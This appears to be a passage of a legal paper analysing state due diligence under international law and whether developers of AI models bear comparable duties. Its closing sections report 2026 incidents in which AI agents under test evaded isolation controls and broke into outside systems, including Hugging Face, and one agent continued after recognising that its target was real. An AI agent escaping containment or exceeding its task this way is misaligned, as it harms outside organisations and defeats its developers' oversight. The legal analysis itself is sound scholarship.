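In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew of the mines in its waters. The Court required less in the Bosnian case, holding that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as it learns of a serious risk, or "should normally have learned" of it. Serbia's leaders knew how deeply the two communities in the region hated each other, and on 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed President Slobodan Milošević to let the Red Cross register the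 prisoners from Srebrenica. The judges thought that the authorities could hardly have been unaware of the danger, even if nobody had told them of the plan.

Under the climate opinion, states must also actively seek the scientific information they need to assess how likely and how serious the harm is, so deliberate ignorance is not a defence. A state that lacks the resources to obtain this information may have an excuse. States must not ignore plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain.

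This approach to evidence would suit a claim against the developer of a hosted model better than one against the developer of an open-weight model. A hosted model's developer may be the only party with records of what its users did, much as Albania was the only party with lookouts on its coast. But under the Corfu Channel judgment, a court could not infer knowledge from the existence of the records alone. The claimant would still need evidence, like the experiment at the monastery, that a developer keeping a normal watch would have noticed the misuse.

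### Capacity to influence the wrongdoer

The Court tied Serbia's duty to its capacity to effectively influence the people who were likely to commit genocide or were already doing so. The duty could not depend on control of territory, because Serbia did not govern Srebrenica. Serbia's capacity depended partly on its distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with the main actors. International law also limits what a state can do, so a state that cannot lawfully send troops has to rely on pressure, money or diplomacy.

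Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention. The Court had also ordered it in 1993 to ensure that armed units it directed or supported, and people subject to its "control, direction or influence", did not commit genocide. Serbia claimed that it had been powerless, which the judges found hard to reconcile with its influence. For them, it was enough that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the massacre and manifestly did not use them. They did not require proof that it could definitely have stopped the massacre, and it would not have helped Serbia to prove that its efforts would have failed.

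This reasoning is in tension with the Congo judgment of two years earlier, in which the Court treated Uganda's lack of control over the rebels outside Ituri as decisive and did not consider its influence over them. The two judgments do not formally conflict, because the Court said in 2007 that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention. But the 2007 approach suits a duty to prevent better, since that duty matters most when the harmful conduct cannot be attributed to the state.

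### Reasonable measures

Milošević may have warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, not to carry out the killings. Wesley Clark, an American general, testified that Milošević told him during the peace talks later that year that he had given this warning and that Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying this. The Court treated his remarks to Mladić as evidence that he knew of the danger, and still concluded that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to prevent the massacre. A warning without any follow-up may therefore hurt a government's case more than it helps, because it proves that the government knew of the danger and is not enough to show that it tried to prevent it.

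Serbia did so little that the International Court of Justice did not need to decide how much would have been enough. The Court gave more detail in its climate opinion, which requires states to adopt suitable rules for public and private operators and to monitor and enforce compliance. It repeated from its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay that diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules. The Court had faulted Uganda for much the same reason after nobody checked whether President Museveni's order was having any effect. States must also assess risks in advance and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states.

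How much a state must do depends on its circumstances. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and may also rise as scientific knowledge improves. States should use readily available technology, although its cost matters, and should take account of current standards, including some non-binding ones. Wealthier and better organised states must do more. A poor state must do what it can with its resources, and cannot use its lack of means to justify undue delay or a general exemption.

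On climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent" and required a heightened degree of vigilance because the risk to the climate is indisputably established and affects every state. It still treated the duty as one of conduct, repeating from the Bosnian judgment that a state does not have to succeed in all circumstances. The stringent standard therefore doesn't automatically apply to other dangers. Holding AI developers to an equally strict standard would require comparable evidence about the particular misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon. The Court's point about available technology would be easier to apply to developers. A developer that omitted a cheap safeguard used by most of its competitors would have difficulty explaining why.

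### When the breach occurs

Under Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach continues for as long as the event lasts and remains contrary to the obligation. The Commission's example is the Canadian smelter, where the breach lasted as long as the pollution did.

A state's duty to prevent genocide begins before any killing starts, and the Court explained in the Bosnian case that it would be absurd otherwise. But a state that ignored the danger is not in breach if the killing never starts. The judges therefore examined Serbia's efforts only in relation to Srebrenica, the one place where they had found that genocide took place.

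The rule is lenient towards careless states when, by luck, no harm occurs. Procedural duties partly make up for this. Under environmental law, a state must assess the likely effects of a planned activity that may cause significant harm across a border, and may have to notify its neighbours. These duties are separate from the duty to prevent the harm, so a neighbour can complain about a missing assessment before any harm occurs.

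In the climate opinion, the Court also stated more broadly that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant harm to the environment. The Court did not explain how this fits with Article 14(3). It may have seen no need to, because it had found that emissions were already causing significant harm to the climate.

### Three invented cases

Under the Corfu Channel principle, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate its neighbour's rights. For example, if a state knows that an armed gang plans to raid a town across the border, it must not let the gang use its territory for the raid.

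In one version of the story, the government doesn't know about the gang, which meets in a private house, buys its weapons abroad and attracts no attention from a competent police force. After the raid, the neighbour cannot win just by showing that the gang came from across the border. It would have a much better case if it had sent the government three letters giving the address of the house and the government had left them unopened. A court applying the Bosnian test would find that the government should have known.

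Now suppose that the government learns of the plan two days in advance but is losing a civil war, and the gang's valley lies behind rebel lines. It has no police there and no contact with anyone the gang might listen to. It does not have to stop the gang if it cannot. But it can probably still warn its neighbour by telephone, and Albania was responsible for failing to give such a warning. Many states that cannot stop a wrongdoer can still alert the victim. The government would not be responsible if it passed on what it knew, or if it could not do even that.

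Finally, suppose the government knows about the plan and has police stationed nearby. The interior minister orders the local police chief to break up the gang, hears nothing back and doesn't follow up. The chief ignores the order, and the gang raids the town. The state is in breach even if the minister sincerely wanted the gang stopped. The chief is an official, so his inaction counts as the state's, and the ministry could have found out that he was doing nothing.

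If the chief had instead searched the right house and missed the gang by an hour, the state would probably have met its duty, even though the town would have suffered just as much. If the gang had quarrelled and gone home before the raid, the state would not have breached its duty, despite the minister's carelessness.

### One general duty or many separate ones

In most of these decisions, the Court could identify a specific rule that required prevention. Lawyers disagree about whether states also have a general duty of due diligence, which would require them to prevent serious harm by others even where no specific rule covers it. In the Bosnian case, the Court expressly declined to say whether this general duty exists.

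Supporters of a general duty can cite the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the Court described an obligation of "every State" and derived it from principles rather than a treaty. They can also point out that similar considerations recur across very different fields. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) sets out a general regime of due diligence, which special regimes such as environmental law and human rights law develop. The diligence required depends on the state's knowledge, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the harm, the degree of risk, the severity of the harm, and the vulnerability or special status of those the duty protects. A general regime would give a court facing a new kind of danger an existing standard to start from. However, Besson also writes of "obligations of x with due diligence", which suggests that diligence is a way of performing some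 other duty and would not be enough on its own.

The main objection is that states have not agreed to anything so broad. The dispute has been sharpest over computer attacks, because attackers are hard to identify and can route their operations through several countries. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN recommended that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but called this a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, says that a binding rule already exists. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have expressed scepticism about this.

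*Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) argues that states already have a "patchwork" of duties that require due diligence, a standard of conduct like reasonable care in domestic law. It therefore rejects the choice between a single duty and no duty at all. The paper identifies four kinds of duty that matter for cyber operations: the Corfu Channel principle, the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, the duty to protect human rights, and duties under the laws of war. These rules cover new technology unless states have agreed otherwise, so a government that lets criminals attack a foreign hospital from servers on its territory could be in breach even if no rule mentions computers.

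One might object that this patchwork almost amounts to a general duty, since two of its four parts already apply to all states and to a wide range of harms.

The two approaches lead to much the same result when the harm starts on a state's own territory. They differ when the wrongdoers are abroad and the state has only influence over them, as Uganda had over the Congolese rebels outside Ituri. A court applying a general duty would ask what Uganda could have done with that influence. Under the patchwork, the DRC would first have to find a rule that required Uganda to use it.

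Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes a more radical solution, a secondary rule of due diligence that could help courts decide when a state is responsible in connection with the conduct of private people, whatever the field of law. Most lawyers place due diligence among the primary rules, which tell states what to do. The International Law Commission considered it while preparing its articles on state responsibility, but included no provision on it. Yet the Commission derived several of its secondary rules by generalising from primary ones, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that the same method could work for due diligence.

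The difficulty is that a court cannot decide whether a state was diligent without knowing what the state had to prevent and for whose benefit, and only a primary rule can settle that. A secondary rule of diligence might also blur the distinction between attributing private conduct to a state and holding the state responsible for its own inaction, which the Court kept clear in its climate opinion. Mackenzie-Gray Scott presents the idea as a direction for future practice, and it is not current law.

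The patchwork account describes the present law better. It explains why the Court looked for a specific source for the duty in each case, and why it was careful in 2007 not to generalise from the Genocide Convention.

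## Why the ruling binds states and not AI companies

Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice. The DRC could sue Uganda there, but not Victoria, the trading company that General Kazini protected, and nobody can sue an AI company there. A judgment binds only the states in the case, but the 2005 ruling matters to other states because it interprets rules that bind them too.

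A different court could not apply the ruling to AI companies either, because the duties that Uganda broke came from the laws of war. An AI company has no army and occupies no territory, so it cannot breach an occupier's duty to keep order, however badly its users behave. International law does cover some private conduct. For example, a court can convict a company director who takes part in pillage, which is a war crime. But convicting a director for taking part in a crime does not imply that the company had a duty to police its customers.

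International law places few other duties directly on companies, and even lawyers who want it to do more about AI tend to accept this. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, proposes a system of due diligence for companies that supply computing power, but does not claim that international law imposes a general duty of due diligence on them. States would owe that duty and carry it out by regulating the companies.

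### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are the nearest thing to a worldwide standard for companies. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) explains that they give every company a responsibility to respect human rights across its operations and business relationships. Companies should carry out "human rights due diligence", a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for risks to human rights. The phrase is confusing because due diligence here is a procedure for a company to follow, not a standard by which a court judges its efforts.

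Under the Principles, a company should avoid contributing to abuses, and should also try to prevent abuses linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them. This would cover a developer that sells a firm access to a hosted model, which the firm then uses for illegal surveillance. It is less clear that a stranger who downloads an open-weight model has a business relationship with the developer.

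However, the Principles are not a treaty, and the Council's endorsement did not turn them into law. They refer to a state's "duty" to protect human rights but only to a company's "responsibility" to respect them. A later UN Human Rights Council text calls states the "primary duty-bearers" and merely encourages companies to implement the Principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has issued more detailed advice for businesses that develop or use AI. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes this advice as a framework for managing risk. A company that ignores the Principles and the OECD's advice may lose customers or break a national law that makes part of them compulsory, but it does not break international law.

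### The duties of a developer's home state

The Court's reasoning about private looters can apply to AI developers indirectly, through the states where they operate. Uganda had to restrain private looters in Ituri because it had authority over the district. A government also has authority over its own territory, and it may have to use that authority when companies there make models that people use to cause harm abroad.

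In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that states already have such duties. They apply to AI the same "patchwork" of duties they had earlier applied to computer attacks. They wrote the chapter in July 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so most of their examples are about facial recognition, social media algorithms and autonomous weapons.

Coco and Dias start from the Corfu Channel principle on harmful uses of a state's territory and apply it to risks that the state should have known about. In one of their examples, state A allows companies on its territory to use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B that the software was not trained to recognise. They conclude that state A should have known this use could undermine the rights of state B and its people, because researchers have documented that AI fails in situations it was not trained for.

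They also rely on the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, often called the no-harm principle. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and the activity that causes it may be lawful. The principle covers a small chance of disaster as well as a high chance of significant harm. Scientific evidence of a risk is enough, so the state need not know about a particular attack or attacker, but it does have to keep up with new technology. The principle would therefore be easier to apply to a government that has never heard of a particular criminal but knows what the models built on its territory can do.

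Under human rights law, states must also protect people within their jurisdiction from foreseeable abuses by private users of AI. This duty may not cover victims of cross-border misuse, who are in another country, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life protects them. It cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which found that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the activity that caused it originated on their territory. The paper treats the extension to AI as clear, but the court was discussing environmental damage.

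Coco and Dias suggest that a diligent state would require developers to assess the effects of an AI system throughout its life, including harm that third parties might foreseeably cause with it. The state would also have independent experts audit the system, pass adequate laws before authorising its development or sale, and investigate when something went wrong. Luo suggests that suppliers of computing power could identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activities and cut off access in defined cases. The state would demand more of suppliers with more control over the equipment and more leverage over the customer.

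This argument works better for malfunctions than for misuse. Coco and Dias rely mainly on AI's well-known tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions to infer that a state should have known of the danger. But when a criminal uses a model to break into a computer network, the model may work perfectly. A claimant would need other evidence that the state should have foreseen the break-in, such as earlier attacks with similar models or tests in which the model had broken into networks.

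### The UN human rights office's report

In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on what due diligence requires of states when AI puts human rights at risk. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the report treats due diligence as an obligation of states, rooted in the Corfu Channel case and the Canadian smelter arbitration. The duty depends on whether harm was foreseeable, so a state that ought to know about a documented risk, such as a biased algorithm, cannot excuse inaction by claiming surprise. The office also thinks AI's opacity and scale increase what states must do. It describes "jurisdictional gaps", in which companies collect data, process it and deploy the resulting system in different countries, and no state oversees the whole system.

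CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the UN human rights office says states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. The office says supervisory authorities should be able to require independent audits in higher-risk areas. If states cannot reduce the risks enough, they should prohibit particular uses or not deploy some systems.

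The report is good support for the claim that states must regulate developers, but it has less on criminals who misuse models across borders. It focuses mostly on governments' own use of AI in welfare, policing and border control, where the typical harms are discrimination and surveillance. Its demanding version of due diligence comes from an Inter-American opinion on climate change, a danger for which the scientific evidence is unusually strong. The report is not binding, and García Salamanca points out that it proposes no way to make an unwilling state comply.

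### Is this already the law?

States have not agreed how much harm, or what kind, would trigger a duty over AI developers. The International Law Commission's articles on harm across borders, from which Coco and Dias take their definition of "significant", cover only physical effects. Coco and Dias reply that the Commission limited the articles in this way for practical reasons, and that states have recognised some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about nuclear damage. That may be enough to cover the theft of private data, but it is hard to say when the harm from a disinformation campaign becomes significant.

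ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a new agreement that would avoid some of this uncertainty. Its binding rules would cover only extreme dangers, such as the use of advanced AI for biological or cyber attacks, and only systems above a certain threshold of computing power and capability. The proposal follows the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when states agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. But the threshold is still a proposal, so a court could not apply it to a state today.

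State practice is another problem, since governments are still divided over whether a binding duty applies even to ordinary computer attacks. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands among those that accept one. The landmark cases that Coco and Dias cite concern things like mines, fumes and pulp mills, and extending them to the supervision of software companies would be a considerable step.

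The International Law Commission took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to study it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* notes that in her first report, in 2026, Ridings acknowledges that this area lacks clarity. The notice for her lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast raises the question of whether the International Court of Justice has allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. If it has, a duty over AI developers would be much easier to establish.

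A home state may also know little about misuse. The developer of a hosted model may see what its users are doing, but a private company's knowledge does not automatically count as the government's. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, perhaps only that person knows what it is being used for. Even a government that looks for risks may learn only that somebody will probably misuse a model, which is much vaguer than Albania's knowledge of a minefield off its coast.

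The case for a duty is therefore strongest when a government receives a specific warning and can act on it. One could reasonably read the no-harm principle as requiring states to regulate developers in advance, but it would be hard to show that states have accepted such a duty.

### AI in a state's own armed forces

A state that uses AI in its own army is in a different position, because the army is one of its organs. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) considers attribution to the state straightforward in this case, whether a person or an AI system carried out the individual action.

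Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that the rules of attribution assume a human being acted or failed to act. If a machine chooses a target and fires before its operator can react, the operator has arguably done nothing that caused the harm. Boutin therefore looks for a human decision that did contribute to it. A soldier who uses image recognition as an aid, and can also see the target, makes that decision personally. If an air-defence system fires automatically once someone activates it, the commanders or officials who chose to deploy it and set its limits made the important decision.

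Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. An operator formally approves each attack but may not have time to check the recommendations. Boutin would then base responsibility on the decision to adopt the system, unless the operator had enough control over the outcome. Either way, the people who made the decision belong to the state, so the state is responsible. Boutin also considers future AI that might act independently of any human decision. A state could be responsible for such AI as an agent under the state's direction or control, but Boutin is wary of this approach because it implies that machines can be agents in their own right.

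Both accounts lead to the same result for present AI systems, but Boutin's is more useful where a rule refers to people. The Hague Convention's rule on soldiers, for example, covers persons "forming part of" an army, and software is not a person.

A state can also break the law before it deploys a system. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. Boutin argues more broadly that states must design military AI to comply with the laws of war, and must stop or rethink a project that cannot comply. An army that buys a system from a company has to ask how the company built it and test whether it complies. Coco and Dias also support early reviews, but they think a state breaches its wider duty to ensure respect for the laws of war only if a violation occurs. So a state bound by Article 36 breaches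 it as soon as it skips the review, while other carelessness in development may have no legal consequence until the system does harm.

A state that supplies military AI to others is responsible in narrower circumstances. It must not knowingly help another state to break international law. Boutin gives the example of a state that supplies an ally with AI-generated targets and then learns that the ally keeps attacking the wrong ones. If the user is an armed group, whether its acts are attributed to the supplier depends on the strict "effective control" test. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, makes a good practical case for the looser "overall control" test, arguing that opaque AI makes it even harder to prove that a state directed a particular attack.

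### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a developer in state A makes a model, and a criminal gang in state B uses it to shut down the computers of a hospital in state C. The hospital has to turn patients away, and some of them die.

State B has the clearest duty, because the attackers are on its territory. If state C sends it the gang's address during the attack and the police do nothing, state B has probably broken the Corfu Channel principle, provided the principle applies to computer attacks. If the attackers work for state B's intelligence service, the attack is state B's own act. Ireland, for example, officially holds that a cyber operation which seriously compromises a healthcare system can be an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs.

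State A's position depends on how the developer released the model. Suppose the developer hosts it on servers in state A. On Monday, state C warns state A that a particular account is attacking hospitals. State A has the legal power to have the account closed, but does nothing until Friday. State C would have a good case, because state A knew that someone was using computers on its territory for the attack and could have stopped it.

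Without the warning, state C would have to argue that state A should have required developers to monitor for such attacks. The deaths would easily count as significant harm, but state C would still have to show that the danger was foreseeable and that a reasonable government would have required monitoring. If state A had required it and the gang had evaded a competent monitoring system, state A would probably have met its duty.

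If the gang had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it in state B, a warning on Monday would have come too late for state A to withdraw the model. State C would have to complain about what state A did before the release, such as letting the developer publish the model without testing whether it could attack networks. That complaint would rest almost entirely on the no-harm principle. Coco and Dias think a state breaches that principle only if it also fails to compensate the victims, so on their view state A could still avoid a breach by paying them. States have no settled system for such payments. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks for precedents in the rules on nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, including shared funds and liability without fault.

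State C may also have failed its own patients. It has a duty to protect people within its jurisdiction, and it could be in breach of that duty if it knew a public hospital's computers were badly insecure and left them that way for years.

The developer would not have broken international law in any of these versions, even if its staff had watched the attack and done nothing. That inaction would have disregarded the Guiding Principles, but the hospital could not sue over that. Any claim against the developer would have to rest on national law.

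## The argument from analogy: who counts as a developer's own forces

A national court or legislature could still borrow reasoning from the Congo judgment. The most useful part is the finding on private looters in Ituri, whom Uganda had to restrain although they were not its soldiers. Applied to the developer of a hosted model, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls the setting in which others act must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm there.
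2. The developer of a hosted model controls the setting in which its users act.
3. The developer knows, or has reason to know, that some users will try to do serious harm.
4. The developer has means of reducing that risk.
5. The developer is therefore responsible if it fails to use those means and serious harm follows.

On this argument, the developer is responsible for its own omission and the user is still responsible for the crime. The argument doesn't cover open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls the setting once people run the model on their own computers. It also doesn't cover harm by the developer's own staff or AI systems, for which the Court's reasoning about Ugandan soldiers is the closer comparison.

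### Does controlling a setting create a duty?

The Court never stated premise 1. It applied Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, which covers only territory where an army has replaced the local government's authority with its own. An occupier must keep order largely because it has displaced the people who used to do so. Developers have not displaced anyone in this way. If someone uses a hosted model to defraud a pensioner in Leeds, the police there have the same powers as before.

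This objection defeats premise 1 in its broad form. A landlord or a telephone company also controls a setting in which others act, and few people would want either to supervise everything that happens there. But a narrower version is still defensible. The police can investigate a fraud afterwards, but they cannot watch or interrupt a conversation with a hosted model as it happens. Often only the developer can. That supports a duty to look for serious misuse, to stop serving the person responsible and, when someone is in immediate danger, to warn people who can help, but not a general duty to keep order.

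The location of the victims is another difference. Article 43 protects the inhabitants of occupied territory, whereas the pensioner may never have used the model. The Corfu Channel case is a better precedent, since Albania owed a warning to outsiders and had not displaced any other authority. A careful version of the argument would therefore use Ituri to support a duty to supervise and Corfu to support a duty to protect outsiders. These rules have separate sources, and a court would have to justify combining them.

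An occupier's duty to keep order does not depend on whether the occupation is lawful. The International Court of Justice held that any justification for Uganda's occupation of Ituri "would be of no relevance" to whether Uganda was an Occupying Power, and an army that occupies territory in lawful self-defence has the same duty. The analogy therefore does not fail merely because selling access to a model is lawful and Uganda had no right to be in Ituri.

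Lawfulness does affect how much we can reasonably demand. Most people use hosted models for legitimate purposes, and precautions against misuse will hinder them too. In American law, negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers it to stricter rules for AI developers, partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Due diligence can also take account of those benefits.

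### Control, knowledge and means

Users don't take orders from a developer as soldiers do from a state, which is a good reason not to treat their acts as the developer's own. But this doesn't defeat premise 2, because the traders who looted in Ituri were not under Uganda's orders either. A developer has more control than Uganda had in one respect, because it can choose its customers and later close their accounts, whereas Uganda could not choose who lived in Ituri. It is also more closely involved in what its users do, because a hosted model does part of the work for them on computers that the developer runs or rents.

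Premise 3 is true only in a weak sense. A developer knows that somebody will misuse its model much as a carmaker knows that somebody will drive drunk, and under the Corfu Channel judgment, a court cannot infer knowledge of a particular act from control alone. But general knowledge can still require general measures. A developer that knows fraudsters use chatbots has reason to monitor for fraud, and one that receives a report about a particular account has reason to investigate it. Only the case of the reported account resembles the evidence about Victoria, the trading company in Ituri, because General Kazini knew whom he was protecting.

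A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge may also encourage companies not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them, although society relies heavily on developers to do both. The Court addresses this problem for states by requiring them to actively look for information about serious risks. A court can apply the same rule to a company only if it can work out what a proper search would have found, which is difficult when few outsiders understand the technology. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need powers to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

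The main trouble with premise 4 is that the means available to developers include reading people's conversations and refusing their requests. Many people do not want a private company to police speech. Its employees answer to no electorate and may prefer to avoid any topic that could embarrass the company. Their mistakes will affect novelists, security researchers and nurses who ask about overdoses.

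This is a strong objection to a duty to prevent anything offensive or misleading. It is much weaker against a duty to prevent serious crimes, since a developer that stops someone from breaking into a hospital's computers is not suppressing an opinion. Article 43 also limits what an occupier may do, because it must respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented from doing so. By analogy, a developer could not use its duty to prevent misuse as an excuse to ignore laws on privacy and free expression.

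The remaining category is public information that is usually harmless but that some people could use to cause harm, such as much of toxicology. Reasonable developers will disagree about which of this information their models should provide. Such disagreement is compatible with a standard of due diligence but not with an obligation of result.

Even if all four premises are true, a developer that took reasonable steps and still missed a criminal would not be responsible. The closest corporate equivalent to Kazini's protection of Victoria would be a sales manager who keeps a profitable account open after the safety team has reported it for fraud. The judgment gives less support for holding a developer responsible when its staff overlooked the account.

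### Soldiers, inhabitants and rebels

The Court's scheme can be extended from users of hosted models to everyone else whose conduct might be the developer's concern.

| Who does the harm | Counterpart in the Congo case | Result if the comparison holds | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's employees | Ugandan soldiers | The act is the company's own, whatever precautions it took | Employees are not an army at war |
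| AI agents that the developer runs for its own purposes | Ugandan soldiers | The act is the company's own, whatever precautions it took | The rules of attribution assume that a human being acted |
| Users of a hosted model | Private persons in Ituri | The company is responsible only if it failed to take reasonable measures | The developer has not displaced the police |
| Users of an open-weight model | Rebels outside Ituri | The company has no duty to restrain them after release | The developer chose to give up control |

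The comparison with the rebels is the weakest. Uganda supported particular groups whose aims it knew, whereas a developer that publishes an open-weight model gives it to everybody, including people who will use it to defend themselves. Uganda probably had some influence over Bemba's fighters, but a developer usually has none over a stranger who already has the model. Even a court that followed the Bosnian judgment and looked for influence instead of control would therefore find little for the developer to do after release, so any serious complaint would have to be about the decision to release the model.

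### AI agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, two developers disclosed that some of their AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests of how well the agents could carry out such attacks. An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs, to complete a task. These incidents resemble looting by a state's own soldiers much more than misuse by customers.

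OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the more serious case. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and obtained some private data. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

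OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, so they reached those systems without breaking out of the test environment. One older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest one stopped.

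If these agents count as a developer's own forces, the phrase "no human directed" would be no defence, because Uganda was responsible for soldiers who disobeyed Museveni's direct order. The misunderstanding with Irregular would not help Anthropic either, since an army that sends soldiers across a border with the wrong map is still responsible for what they do there. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this is a statement about engineering, not an admission of legal liability.

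There are good reasons to accept the comparison. A developer trains its agents, gives them their tasks and runs them on machines it chooses, so it has more power over them than a general has over a soldier. Kateka could argue that a Ugandan soldier who stole gold was acting for himself, but an agent has no private life, and OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to pass the test OpenAI had set them.

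The main doubt is whether we can attribute software's conduct to anyone. Boutin avoids this problem for military AI by looking for the human decision behind the machine's act, which here would be the decision to run dangerous tests with reduced safeguards and inadequate isolation. But responsibility then depends on how good that decision was, unless we also accept a rule that a company is responsible for its agents' conduct however good its decisions were.

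California already has part of such a rule. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect in January, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This provision resembles the international rule that a state cannot escape responsibility for an official's conduct by arguing that he exceeded his instructions.

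The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relied on that section when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. Its claim combines the Court's two findings on Ugandan soldiers. LASST argued for attribution when it said that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the same suit as one about failing to rein in agents that OpenAI knew were out of control, which is closer to a breach of a duty of vigilance.

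Section 1714.46 may not be enough for LASST to win. The state's computer crime law, on which LASST also relies, covers someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission. Even if the agents' intrusion counts as OpenAI's act, LASST has to show whose knowledge counts. It is possible that no human at OpenAI knew about the intrusion at the time, although some agents had noted in their written reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task. International law mostly avoids this difficulty because the ban on pillage did not require the DRC to prove what anyone in the Ugandan government knew. LASST also has to show an injury of its own, and it cites the hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It is seeking a court order against further intrusions, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

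The section would also do little for victims of ordinary misuse. A developer whose customer has committed fraud can blame the customer, so it does not need to argue that the AI acted autonomously.

Agents that customers use fall somewhere in between. Under the International Law Commission's articles, when one state lends an official to another, the official's conduct counts as the borrower's if the borrower has exclusive direction and control over the official. A customer who tells a hosted agent to break into a bank is responsible for the break-in, but the customer's control is not exclusive, because the developer's instructions and filters still apply to the agent. If the customer had asked only for help with a tax return and the agent broke into the bank to find a missing figure, the agent would have been acting more like one of the developer's own forces, and it would be odd to call the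 break-in misuse.

### What OpenAI knew, and whether strict responsibility is wise

Even without attribution, a court could examine how carefully OpenAI supervised its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the tests. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were.

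The Congo judgment suggests that this explanation would not be a complete defence, because Kazini's silence did not excuse the Ugandan government for failing to check on its troops. OpenAI has not suggested that anyone hid anything, but an organisation that fails to pass on its own warnings has no better excuse than one whose general conceals them. However, OpenAI acted against the problems it had recognised, whereas Kazini did almost nothing.

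Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, takes a much harsher view in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. He calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and argues that it was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If this is true, it matters in the same way as repeated misconduct by soldiers, because a long run of incidents makes it harder to treat any one of them as a surprise.

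These are allegations, and the accounts differ on at least one detail. Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI itself says that its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that its staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and that OpenAI's spokesperson thinks the state has singled the company out for problems that other developers share. Bonta's suit and LASST's are both based on Californian law, so either could succeed without the Congo ruling.

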